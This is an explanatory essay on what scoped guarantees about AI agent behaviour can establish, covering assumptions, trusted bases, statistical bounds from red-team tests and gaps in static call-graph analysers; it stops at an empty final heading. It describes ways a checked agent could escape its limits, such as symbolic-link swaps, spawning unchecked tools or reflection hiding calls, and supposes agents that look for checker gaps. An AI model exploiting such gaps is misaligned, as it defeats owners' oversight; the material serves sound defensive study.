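# What scoped guarantees about agent behaviour can and cannot establish

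## What a guarantee with a limited scope says

A scoped guarantee is a claim that a system will not fail in a stated way, or will fail at no more than a stated rate, as long as the listed assumptions hold. Programmers have long made such claims. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) dates automatic reasoning about program behaviour to the compilers of the early 1960s, and engineers have since used it to look for bugs and to prove that software has no bugs of a given kind. Developers now want similar guarantees for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code, moving files and sending messages. Nobody can check everything an agent might do, so a guarantee about one leaves some behaviour or conditions out, and its usefulness depends a good deal on which ones.

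A guarantee with a limited scope has the general form "if assumptions A hold, property G holds on every path in scope C". A path is one course the system's behaviour can take from start to finish, and the scope is the set of behaviours, inputs and properties the guarantee covers.

Take an agent that may read files in a single folder, called "reports", and nowhere else. It works by writing short programs, and a checker examines each program before it runs. The owner might fill in the letters like this:

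- A: the operating system behaves as documented, and nobody else rearranges the folder while a program runs.
- G: the program opens no file outside "reports".
- C: every program the agent submits that opens files through the programming language's own file functions.

Suppose A fails because a colleague's backup job replaces a file in "reports" with a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file somewhere else) just after the check. The program then opens the link and reads the payroll. The check was correct, but we can't conclude anything from the guarantee once A is false.

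Or suppose A holds but G was the wrong property. The agent reads a confidential draft in "reports", which it is allowed to do, and posts it on a public website. The owner wanted secrecy but wrote a rule about reading. G is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and the check that the system meets G can be flawless even when G is a bad specification.

The system can also leave C if one of the agent's programs starts a second program, such as a file compression tool, and that tool opens the payroll. To get from "checked programs open no outside file" to "the agent reads no outside file", the owner needs effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the checked interface. The owner can list this assumption under A or build it into C, but leaving it out of both leaves a gap in the argument.

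Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give this kind of guarantee for agents that spend money and book travel. In their design, an agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. They prove that the agreed limits then hold for every agent, including hostile ones, under certain assumptions. Coverage is the assumption that the models of the tools include everything the tools can really do. Fidelity is the assumption that the contract's records stay true of the world, and adequacy is the assumption that keeping to the written limits gives the parties the protection they wanted. For instance, a ledger that stays within budget does not rule out extra fees from the payment service. Proofs show that a system fits a model, but showing that the model fits the world requires other evidence.

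### What stays trusted

A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has checked as part of it. For the folder agent, this includes the operating system, the hardware and the checker.

A good trusted base is small and written down. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), proved its C code correct and published a list of their assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works to its specification. The developers add that faults can still occur in these parts. The list is useful because a sceptic can use it to decide where to look for faults.

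Checking tools belong in the trusted base too, unless something else checks them. Many software proofs depend on a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, to establish that no counterexample exists. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) built a system in which AI agents write proved checkers for solvers' answers, and found soundness defects in five solvers and in three programs meant to check proofs. The system also freezes each specification after review so that the agents cannot weaken it, but Philipp points out that a wrong specification can be frozen just as easily. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software written by AI agents, describes the same remaining risk of a correct proof of a wrong specification. It also identifies a risk from the compiler, which is unproved and translates the proved source code into the code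 the machine runs.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A checker can miss a failure by passing a program that will open the payroll, or raise a false alarm by warning about a program that never would. A sound checker never passes a program that can fail in the way checked for, and a complete checker never raises a false alarm.

Different communities use the words in opposite ways. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces this to a single definition, that an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. A verifier claims that no errors exist, so a sound verifier misses none. A bug finder claims that a particular bug is real, so a sound bug finder gives only genuine warnings but may miss many bugs. Here "sound" always has the verifier's meaning.

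Behind the two errors lie two ways of simplifying. Say a program builds a file name from a variable that can only hold "january" or "february". A checker that treats the variable as possibly holding any text at all will raise a false alarm. This is over-approximation: treating more behaviours as possible than really are. Now say the checker ignores symbolic links. It treats fewer behaviours as possible than really are, which is under-approximation, and it will miss the program that follows a link to the payroll. (Designers call an analysis "soundy" when it handles most of a language soundly and deliberately ignores a known few features.)

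One shortcut can make an analyser both verify a false assertion and raise a false alarm about a true one. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) describes a test in which six analysers were given a loop that counts from 0 to 100,000, containing the false assertion that the counter never equals 13. SMACK, a software verifier, reported the assertion as verified. Its designers explained that the tool replaced large constants with small ones to save time, and had turned 100,000 into 10, so the counter never reached 13. For the same reason, SMACK raised a false alarm about the true assertion that the counter does not equal 10 after the loop.

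No checker can avoid both errors for every program. For any program Q, we can write a new program that simulates Q and then opens the payroll. The new program breaks the folder rule exactly when Q eventually stops. A checker that judged all such programs correctly could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for every program.

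The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because it allows a checker to answer "maybe". A checker can report "safe" when it has a proof and "maybe" otherwise, and the owner can refuse to run the maybes. This blocks some useful work but preserves soundness. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since, as Møller and Schwartzbach note, one that always answers "maybe" is also sound. In practice, a sound analysis can leave a lot undecided. Smaragdakis describes one for Java, built to be sound by definition, that could bound the possible values of only about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. The owner can also narrow the question. If the agent may only ask for one named file at a time, a gate can look up where the file really is and compare that with the folder, and no theorem rules this out.

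### Proofs, rates and lists of tests

A guarantee such as "the agent does not read outside its folder" can rest on any of three different kinds of evidence.

A proof covers every case in scope, including programs nobody has thought of yet. Its weak points are the assumptions, the specification and the trusted base.

A statistical bound limits the rate of failure over a stated distribution of cases. Suppose the owner draws 1,000 of the agent's programs at random, runs them, and sees none of them open an outside file. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 trials. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 programs a day could fail about 30 times a day.

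This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no complications in series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists also use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that has not appeared in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

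*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which people try to draw harmful output from an AI model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent, but often they aren't. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as a single trial. Test writers also tend to write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction leaves about 29% of the nominal count. As a rough guide, 1,000 clean trials then count as about 290 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

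The guarantee also depends on the distribution the programs were sampled from. If none of the owner's 1,000 sampled programs used a symbolic link, and next month half of them do, the 0.3% figure no longer applies to the programs the owner cares about. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking test cases to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on failures in real use.

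Published results of zero failures are hard to interpret for a related reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted thirty times. A reported "0%" might not mean zero failures if the denominator and rounding rule aren't given.

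The third kind of support is a list of passed tests. Suppose an engineer writes 50 programs that try to escape the folder, and the checker stops all 50. This is evidence about those 50 programs. It doesn't give an escape rate, because the engineer picked the cases rather than sampling them, and it doesn't prove the guarantee, because a 51st program might escape. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. Well-chosen tests can still find failures, and one escape refutes the guarantee if it happened within the scope and while the assumptions held.

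### What the uncovered part costs

Even a perfect proof puts a limit on total risk only if someone knows how often the system leaves the scope. Every failure happens either on covered behaviour or on uncovered behaviour, and failures on uncovered behaviour cannot be more common than uncovered behaviour itself. Hence

P(failure) ≤ P(failure and covered) + P(uncovered).

Suppose a proof covers 95% of the folder agent's actions, and those never fail. The first term is zero and the second is 5%, so the bound on the failure rate is still 5% per action. The true rate may be far lower, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

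Gaps in coverage add up over the course of a task. If a task takes 40 actions, and each independently has a 5% chance of being uncovered, the chance that all 40 are covered is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The agent therefore takes at least one uncovered action in about 87% of its tasks. To bring that down to 5% of tasks, the proof would have to cover about 99.87% of actions. If the uncovered actions are not independent but cluster in a few unusual tasks, most tasks will not include any.

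The same step works for the assumptions if we add the probability that A is false to the right-hand side. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which concerns disasters of very low probability, points out that risk assessments in general give the probability of a hazard on condition that their main argument is correct. If there is one chance in a hundred that an assumption behind the folder proof is false, the proof alone cannot support a bound of one in a million, however careful it is.

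P(uncovered) also depends on who chooses the actions. An attacker who knows that the checker ignores symbolic links will send the agent symbolic links, so an estimate of P(uncovered) from ordinary use will be much too low.

"95% covered" can refer to the share of a program's paths, of its actual use, or of the harm it could do. Suppose a program makes twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row, which gives about a million paths. One decision is whether the file is a symbolic link, and the checker handles only the "no" side, so it covers half the paths. If links turn up in one run in a thousand, the checker covers 99.9% of use. But if the harm in question involves the payroll, and the payroll can be reached only through a link, the checker covers none of that harm.

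Usage data suggest that the share of an agent's actions a guarantee covers can differ widely from the share of harm it covers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls by agents, classified by the company's model Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A guarantee that covered every reversible call and no irreversible one would therefore cover 99.2% of calls. If errors were equally frequent in both groups, and an irreversible error did a thousand times as much damage, that guarantee would cover only about 11% of the expected harm.

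## Program analysers that skip some language features on purpose

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. Most analysers that engineers run on whole programs deliberately leave out some language features. Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues, from universities and companies such as Microsoft and Google, defended this practice in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) and introduced the word "soundy" for it. They wanted other researchers to accept such tools, and in return wanted designers to say openly what their tools skip and to measure the effect.

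The dispute over unsound tools was not new. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues trace the term "soundness" back to logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. For designers of optimising compilers, an improvement to a program was sound if it preserved the program's meaning. In bug detection, soundness came to mean finding every possible error of a certain class, and critics sometimes dismissed tools that did not guarantee this.

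### How a line of text can hide a call

A whole-program analyser usually begins by building a call graph, a map of which methods can call which others. (A method is a named block of code that belongs to a class, which is a template for objects.) The analyser starts from the places where execution can begin, adds the methods that the code there can call, then the methods those can call, and so on until it finds no more. It normally ignores any method that isn't in the graph.

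Reflection makes Java programs hard to analyse because it lets them choose a class or method by name while they run, and the name is ordinary text that can come from a file or a user. JavaScript's eval function goes further and runs text as code. An analyser can detect the call to eval, but the call's effect depends on text that may not exist until the program runs.

This short Java program (without its import lines) runs whichever exporter a settings file names:

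```java
interface Exporter { void run() throws Exception; }

class PlainExporter implements Exporter {
    public void run() { System.out.println("done"); }
}

class PayrollExporter implements Exporter {
    public void run() throws Exception {
        System.out.println(Files.readString(Path.of("/finance/payroll.csv")));
    }
}

public class Main {
    public static void main(String[] args) throws Exception {
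        String name = Files.readString(Path.of("reports/exporter.txt")).trim();
        Exporter o = (Exporter) Class.forName(name)
                         .getDeclaredConstructor().newInstance();
        o.run();
    }
}
```

If the settings file contains the word "PayrollExporter", the program prints the payroll. The owner of an agent that may only read the "reports" folder would want a warning about this program. A common kind of analyser keeps, for every variable, a set of the objects it could hold, and would proceed like this:

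1. Execution begins in `main`, so the analyser examines it.
2. The variable `name` comes from a file, so it could be any text.
3. The analyser can't tell which class `Class.forName(name)` will return. Its designers decided to add no object in such cases, so the set for `o` stays empty.
4. The call `o.run()` has no object to run on, so the analyser adds no call to the graph.
5. Neither version of `run` is on the map, and the analyser never examines the line that opens the payroll.

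The analyser then reports nothing, exactly as it would for a harmless program.

In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) traced a missed call of this kind in OPAL, a Java analyser. OPAL can resolve a class name written as a constant inside the call to `Class.forName`, but not one supplied in any other way. It missed the call even in a test program that stored a fixed name in a variable one line before passing it to `Class.forName`.

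A sound analyser would have to allow for every class the file might name. This is manageable in the exporter program, because `o` is declared as an Exporter and only two of the classes shown qualify. But a program can also pick the method by name, and a sound analyser may then have to assume that the call can run almost any method in the program or its libraries. The 1,000 Android apps collected for *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) had an average of about 133,000 methods each.

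An analyser becomes less precise and slower when it has to assume that a call could reach any of a large number of methods. If a password is among the call's arguments, the analyser has to assume that any of those methods may receive it, store it or write it to a log, so it raises false alarms throughout the program. It also has to pass its sets of possible objects from variable to variable until nothing changes, which takes far longer when the sets have thousands of members than when they have three. Livshits and colleagues point out that modern analysers handle large programs because they are precise, which keeps the sets small. An analyser that gives up precision for soundness may therefore never finish.

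With eval, the worst case includes anything that JavaScript code can do. The usual practice is to treat eval as doing nothing unless the analyser can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues list other features that designers commonly ignore, with the consequences:

| Language | Commonly ignored | What the analyser can miss |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | jumps out of nested calls (setjmp and longjmp), effects of pointer arithmetic | changes to the program's memory |
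| Java and C# | reflection, calls into native code | much of the program, and side effects of the native code |
| JavaScript | eval, code loaded while the program runs, data passed through the web page's structure | code that runs, and flows of data |

### What the manifesto's authors wanted

The manifesto's main factual claim is that its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without deliberately unsound choices. They said that virtually all published whole-program analyses were unsound too. (The claim leaves out modular methods such as type systems, which don't have to model all the data that the parts of a program share.)

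To avoid excusing every shortcut, "In Defense of Soundiness" distinguishes soundy analysers, whose few omissions are deliberate and well known to specialists, from tools designed without regard for soundness.

They did not regard the skipped features as harmless either. They wrote that such features are nearly ubiquitous, and that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size do without eval. Their example for Java is Eclipse, a large programming environment. An analyser without some understanding of reflection would probably leave out most of Eclipse's code.

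They defended soundy tools anyway, because many users can live with missed failures. A code editor's autocomplete is still useful if it sometimes leaves out a suggestion. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has an unsound type system but is very useful in large projects.

Their list of uses that tolerate unsoundness also includes security analysis, but the argument is weaker there because people who write malware, unlike programmers who want code completion, have a reason to hide calls from the tool. *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018) notes that malware often uses reflection to try to hide its intent. Samhi and colleagues ran their 13 analysers on Scylla, an Android malware program that uses the operating system's job scheduler to start its malicious code. Only four of the 13 call graphs reached the trigger.

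The manifesto mostly asks for disclosure and measurement. Papers should explain the general implications of their unsound choices and evaluate how those choices affect the programs under study. Researchers should compare an analyser's results with what programs do when they run, and measure how often programs use the features that are hard to analyse. The manifesto reports that none of the C and C++ specialists asked by email and in person could name a reliable survey of those languages' dangerous features.

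They also warned about the phrase "sound modulo X", which means sound apart from feature X. The phrase doesn't help a reader much if nearly every real program uses X.

How much a claim that an analyser is "sound modulo eval" covers depends on what the phrase means. If it means that the analyser is sound for programs that contain no eval, and nearly every large program contains one, the guarantee covers hardly any large programs. It could also mean that the analyser is sound for every run in which no eval executes, which might cover most runs of a program that uses eval only in rarely executed code. A guarantee of this second kind about reflection would be nearly worthless for the exporter program, since every successful run uses reflection before it does anything interesting. To judge the scope, a user needs to know how often the feature executes, as well as how many programs contain it.

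### The objections, and the case for full soundness

In a 2017 post on his blog, Michael Hicks, one of the researchers who later traced OPAL's missed call, reported the objection that "soundy" has no fixed meaning. One soundy analyser may skip reflection while another skips native code, so a user can't tell from the label which failures either could miss. I think this objection to the label is right.

 

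Livshits and colleagues defined a soundy analyser as one that skips language features experts recognise as difficult, so a user who isn't an expert can't tell from the word "soundy" which features are skipped. This objection doesn't apply to their demand for a written list of those features, but a tool that comes with the list hardly needs to be called soundy.

Smaragdakis, another of the ten, later objected to loose uses of "sound" as well. People use it to mean that an analysis works well, that it has a theory behind it, or that someone has proved some property of it, but none of these amounts to soundness.

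Other researchers want analysers that are sound without exceptions. In October 2025, 36 of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The organisers, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, argue in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* that sound analysis has become indispensable for safety-critical embedded software. It is also used in web security, where it can prove that an attacker can't slip database commands into a program's input. Many companies instead rely on analyses of only the surface form of a program, which the organisers say leave systems open to serious flaws.

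One talk at the seminar challenged the assumption that soundness is always impractical. Debasmita Lohar and Anastasia Isychev had compared tools that speed up numerical programs by storing some numbers with fewer digits. Tools that relied on test runs sometimes exceeded the permitted rounding error by several orders of magnitude. Sound tools, with some added techniques, matched or outperformed them while keeping the error within the limit. This is good evidence for numerical benchmarks, but Lohar acknowledged that larger, real-world programs remain a challenge.

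The participants also explained why sound tools are not more widely used. Defining the exact meaning of a real programming language takes a lot of work, modern programs depend on large libraries, and many systems mix several languages. Jingbo Wang said that analyses that never miss a problem can overwhelm developers with false alarms. One discussion group wanted analysers to make their assumptions explicit. A similar request had appeared in the manifesto ten years earlier.

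Programmers can also make soundness easier to achieve by avoiding language features that are hard to analyse. Rafieian and colleagues observe that a sound type system in effect enforces this, since it restricts programmers to programs that it can analyse. This can mean more work for the programmer, who may have to write the exporter program without reflection.

### An exact theorem about an unsound tool

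In *On quantifying the degree of unsoundness of static analyses*, Vardoulakis (2018) explained that theorists tend to avoid unsound analysers because it isn't clear what can be said precisely about them. Vardoulakis, who had also signed the manifesto, proposed rigorous ways to measure unsoundness so that practitioners could compare tools by more than opinion.

In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) made a precise statement of a different kind about RacerD, a tool that Facebook used to look for data races in Java programs. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory at once, at least one writes to it, and they share no lock that would make one wait for the other. Facebook's developers had fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD found.

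RacerD's designers wanted reports that developers would act on, and they accepted that the tool would miss some races. Two colleagues tried to catch more of them by tracking more of the ways different parts of a program can reach the same object. Both attempts caused too many false alarms, and neither went into production.

Gorogiannis and colleagues looked for a theorem about the analyser's alarms. They imagined a simplified language in which any "if" can go either way, whatever its condition, and any loop can stop or continue at any point. They also excluded recursion, in which a method calls itself, because endless recursion can make later code unreachable. A race reported in unreachable code would be a false alarm caused by the analyser's failure to detect that the code never runs.

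The true positives theorem is that every race the analyser reports in this setting occurs in some execution of the simplified program. It may not occur in the original program. Suppose one thread writes to a counter only when a fixed setting is on, and another writes to it only when the setting is off. The two can never write at the same time. In the simplified program, both conditions can go either way, so there is a race, and the analyser may report it without contradicting the theorem. Gorogiannis and colleagues thought such cases would be uncommon because most product code at Facebook used simple locking that didn't depend on conditions. Another company would have to check whether this is true of its own code.

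The theorem does not cover missed races, so a program that produces no reports may still be full of them. Developers reported few missed races in more than a year of use, which is weak evidence that few exist, since a race may do damage only once in a million runs and nobody may trace the damage back to it. After learning of the theorem, RacerD's designers adopted an assumption that can hide races. If a program can reach an object through only one other object, the tool treats everything inside it as equally private. This assumption is consistent with the theorem, because missing a race never makes a report false.

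Gorogiannis and colleagues contrast their guarantee for a race detector with the usual guarantee for an analyser that skips reflection. The usual guarantee excludes runs that use reflection and covers all the others, so the absence of alarms is informative within that scope. For races, they first added behaviours by letting every condition go either way, then reported only races that were real in the enlarged program, so the alarms are informative instead.

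Gorogiannis and colleagues proved the theorem for RacerDX, a modified version of RacerD, but it was not true of RacerD itself. When they ran both tools on a set of real Java projects, RacerDX made between 10% and 57% fewer reports. Some of the lost reports may have been false alarms and others real races, and they note that anyone thinking of replacing RacerD would need to be confident about how many were real. They still argue that RacerDX would have found thousands of races if Facebook had used it from the start. This is plausible given how many RacerD found, but nobody tested it.

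### How many calls the graphs miss

Researchers measure what a call graph misses by running the program, recording the calls it makes, and checking which of them appear in the graph. The share that appear is the graph's recall. Any recorded call absent from the graph is a definite miss. Perfect recall does not prove the graph is complete, because the run may not have reached the code whose calls the graph misses.

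Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (*On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, 2020) compared static call graphs with how 31 real-world Java programs behaved when run. They ran the programs' own tests and added automatically generated ones to reach more of the code. Median recall was 0.884, so a typical graph missed about 12% of the behaviour observed in those runs.

Missing 12% of calls can matter more than it seems to, because an analyser may need to follow several calls in a row to reach a bug. The chance of a gap grows with each call, as it does with each step of an agent's task. If misses were independent, the graph would contain every call in a five-call chain only 54% of the time.

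Recall also varies a lot between tools for the same language. *Tai-e* (2022), which introduces a Java analyser of that name, compares it with three others. On average, Tai-e's graphs contained 91% of the observed calls, against 84% for Qilin, 73% for Spark and 68% for Doop. The analysers could use a log of reflective calls from actual runs as a guide, and Doop did badly partly because it didn't fully use the log.

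The results for Android are much worse. Samhi and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 apps from 2023, modified them to record the methods they executed, and ran each for five minutes with random taps and other inputs. They also gave 13 static analysers an hour per app to build call graphs. Only 126 apps could be analysed by all 13 tools. On those apps, the graphs missed 61% of the executed methods on average, and even the best missed about 40%.

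These figures count methods, so they aren't directly comparable with the Java figures, which count calls. The 126 apps were probably among the simplest, which suggests that the tools would do worse on the rest. The random inputs reached only 8% of an average app's methods, and Samhi and colleagues infer that the true problem is larger. The number of missed methods is certainly larger, but the percentage could be higher or lower, since the code that runs in an app's first five minutes may be unusually hard or easy to analyse.

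Reflection doesn't seem to be the main cause of the missed methods. DroidRA extends the analyser FlowDroid to resolve reflective calls, but with the most precise call-graph algorithm it reduced the average number of missed methods per app only from 1,965 to 1,933. A bigger problem is that Android and other frameworks call an app's methods themselves. For example, when an app starts a background task by calling `execute`, Android later runs the app's method `doInBackground`, although no line of the app calls it. An analyser needs a special rule for each such case. According to Samhi and colleagues, every tool missed at least 35% of the methods that started running without a call from inside the app.

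More precise algorithms missed more methods. Class hierarchy analysis, a crude algorithm, takes the declared type of an object and adds a call to every class that fits it. In the exporter program, it would find both versions of `run`, including the one that opens the payroll. FlowDroid missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with SPARK, which tracks which objects each variable can hold.

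*Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (Islam and Guan, 2026) focuses on methods that obtain sensitive data or could disclose it. Its dataset has 1,055 Android apps, with records of actual runs for 356. The table covers the 261 apps whose records include such methods and for which all five tools produced graphs.

| Tool | Median share of recorded sensitive methods in the graph | Median number of calls in the graph |
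|---|---|---|
| Gator | 95.6% | 1,668,686 |
| NatiDroid | 94.0% | 473,799 |
| Androguard | 78.3% | 229,122 |
| FlowDroid | 36.8% | 13,570 |
| MaMaDroid | 36.6% | 13,655 |

Gator scored high, but its graphs were more than a hundred times the size of FlowDroid's, and it produced a graph for only 733 of the 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory. An overall score can also hide a gap in one area. Across all the apps, FlowDroid's graphs contained only six of the 76 recorded methods that Islam and Guan's broader classification connected with telephony.

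Samhi and colleagues had found that Gator was among the worst tools for missed methods, but Islam and Guan ranked it best. The studies used different apps, counted different methods and set up the tools differently, and neither shows which of these differences explains the reversal. Readers therefore can't assume that a tool's recall in one setting will hold in another. Someone who wants to rely on Gator would have to measure its recall on apps like their own, with the methods they care about.

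### Finding out why a call is missing

A user can't learn from a recall figure whether the analyser has missed anything in their particular program. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz to provide that information. It compares static graphs with recorded runs and looks for calls that are missing from the static graph even though the calling method is in it. An AI agent then proposes a cause and points to the responsible code in the analyser.

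CGRizz accepts the explanation only if three checks succeed. A detector added to the running program must find the suspected pattern at the missed call, a small test program must reproduce the miss, and a warning inserted into the analyser must appear when it processes the pattern.

CGRizz encountered 1,459 calls that three Java analysers, WALA, OPAL and Soot, had missed. It diagnosed 151 individually, and the researchers confirmed each cause by hand. It assigned another 1,227 to causes it had already found, and could not diagnose the remaining 81. When the researchers had it analyse 100 of the 1,227 again from scratch, it found the same cause for 86.

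The 1,459 calls can't be used to calculate a miss rate because CGRizz counts a missed call only if the calling method is already in the graph. One missed call can therefore hide many others further along. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) describes the same dependence between missing calls in JavaScript, and traces each missing call to the data flows the analyser failed to follow.

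Some of the gaps were accidental. Rafieian and colleagues sent 12 reports to the analysers' maintainers. Soot's maintainers confirmed four limitations and fixed three. WALA's maintainers confirmed two and described a third, involving exceptions that Java raises automatically, as an intentional compromise they should document better. A designer's list of deliberate omissions would have left out the accidental ones, so even an honest designer can overstate the scope of a guarantee.

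Small test programs don't reveal enough of these gaps either. Rafieian and colleagues used a collection of short programs, each built around a feature known to be difficult for call graphs. The causes they found there accounted for only 2.9% of the missed calls in real programs. The rest typically involved interactions between an application, its libraries and its frameworks.

Warnings learned from a mixture of programs did much better. The researchers estimated that these warnings would flag 74% of the missed calls in unfamiliar programs for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. The WALA figure varied widely with the choice of programs. On eight new programs, the modified analysers flagged between 75% and 83% of the causes that CGRizz had identified. Nobody knows how many of the warnings are false alarms, because a warning without an observed miss may still point to a missed call that the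 test runs never made.

A user who gets such a warning can sometimes change the program to remove its cause. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent the reports for 47 missed calls and asked it to do this without changing what the program did. It succeeded for 30. In one program, it replaced a connection that Java had set up through reflection with one that the code created directly, and Soot's graph gained 31 calls.

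## Two studies of what analysers assume without checking

A call missing from a call graph does harm only if it hides an error, and recall figures don't measure how often that happens. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) looked for hidden errors of this kind in six projects, using Clousot, Microsoft's static analyser for .NET. The soundiness manifesto called for this kind of measurement in the same year. Some of Clousot's unchecked assumptions were false when the programs ran, but the researchers found no error that Clousot had missed because of them. Another group planted data leaks in Android apps and found that one well-known security analyser missed 73% of the leaks.

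### Writing the assumptions into the program

Clousot checks one method at a time. When a method calls another, Clousot relies on the second method's contract (the programmer's conditions on its inputs and results) instead of analysing its code again. Complete contracts are tedious to write, so Clousot's designers had it assume some of the missing details, such as which data a call may change. They also had it ignore some awkward facts about the language. For example, it treats integers as unlimited, although an ordinary C# integer normally wraps round to a large negative number when it passes 2,147,483,647.

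Christakis and colleagues spent two years compiling a list of these assumptions from publications, tests of the tool and discussions with its designers. They then measured how often eleven kinds of assumption were false:

1. They ran Clousot on a program and used its debugging output to find each place where it had relied on something without checking.
2. At each place they automatically inserted a statement "assumed P", where P is the property that Clousot took for granted.
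3. A second tool turned each "assumed P" into code that checks whether P is true and logs the answer.
4. They ran the project's own tests and counted the assumptions that were false.
5. They read the methods containing false assumptions to see whether Clousot had missed an error there.

Many checkers already have an "assume P" statement, which programmers use to make the checker rely on P. An "assumed P" statement instead records that the checker relied on P without an instruction from the programmer.

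Here is a slightly simplified version of their example about arrays, with the inserted statements:

```csharp
void Update(int[] a, int[] b) {
    assumed !ReferenceEquals(a, b);  // a and b are different arrays
    a[0] = 0;
    assumed !ReferenceEquals(b, a);
    b[0] = 1;
    assert a[0] == 0;
}
```

The method writes 0 at the start of array `a` and 1 at the start of array `b`, then asserts that `a` still starts with 0. This is true if `a` and `b` are different arrays. But a caller can pass the same array under both names, which programmers call aliasing. The 1 then overwrites the 0 and the assertion fails. Tracking every possible alias takes a lot of computation, so Clousot assumes that two names refer to different arrays unless the code explicitly makes them the same, and it gives no warning about the assertion.

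If a test passes one array under both names, the log will contain two false assumptions. The one before `a[0] = 0` is harmless because, although it leaves Clousot with an outdated value for `b[0]`, the program replaces that value before anything reads it. The one before `b[0] = 1` hides the failed assertion. Counting false assumptions doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the code.

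### Seventy false assumptions and no missed error

Clousot analysed 978 methods. It made none of the eleven kinds of assumption in 326 of them (a third), and Christakis and colleagues counted these as soundly analysed. Many were very short, such as methods that only read or set a single value. Clousot made at least one assumption in the other 652, and the projects' tests ran 396 of those.

| Project | Methods analysed | Methods with assumptions that the tests ran | Of these, methods with a false assumption |
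|---|---|---|---|
| BCrypt.Net (password hashing) | 21 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| Boogie (program verification) | 299 | 119 | 2 (1.7%) |
| ClueBuddy (board game) | 139 | 67 | 16 (23.9%) |
| Codekicker.BBCode (text conversion) | 179 | 58 | 2 (3.4%) |
| DSA (data structures) | 213 | 99 | 26 (26.3%) |
| Scrabble (word game) | 127 | 41 | 8 (19.5%) |

Across all six projects, 55 of the 396 methods (14%) contained at least one false "assumed" statement, for a total of 70. Christakis and colleagues inspected all 70 by hand and found no crash or failed assertion that Clousot had missed because of them.

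Most of the causes were mundane. In BCrypt.Net, the assumption that sums don't overflow was false about 102 million times, all in four statements in one loop. The programmers had switched off overflow errors there and probably wanted the numbers to wrap round. Another 22 false statements concerned methods that Clousot assumes return the same result every time. Most of those methods returned a new object on each call, which makes no difference to code that calls them only once.

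This is reassuring for people who use Clousot on similar code, but there are several reasons not to generalise much beyond that. One is that all the tests passed, so the developers had already fixed any errors the tests could detect. Christakis and colleagues accept that this partly explains why they found none. They considered every path and every input of the methods they inspected, so they could have noticed an error that the tests had missed, but the tests also determined where they looked. The tests never ran 256 of the methods with assumptions, and an assumption that holds in every test may still be false in ordinary use.

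The study also left out seven known sources of unsoundness. Clousot assumes, for example, that no other thread interferes with the code, that the method doesn't use reflection, and that the contracts supplied for libraries are correct. The researchers could have inserted "assumed false" wherever a program starts a thread or uses reflection, but the log would have shown a violation every time, even in harmless cases. The 326 "soundly analysed" methods are therefore sound only with respect to the eleven kinds of unsoundness the study covered. Leaving out concurrency matters a good deal, because RacerD found thousands of data races at Facebook.

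The sample is also small. By the rule of three, 70 independent cases with no hidden error are compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases weren't independent: 16 of them came from two classes that implement linked lists. The programmers also weren't trying to deceive Clousot, so the result may not carry over to AI agents that look for gaps.

### Data leaks planted in Android apps

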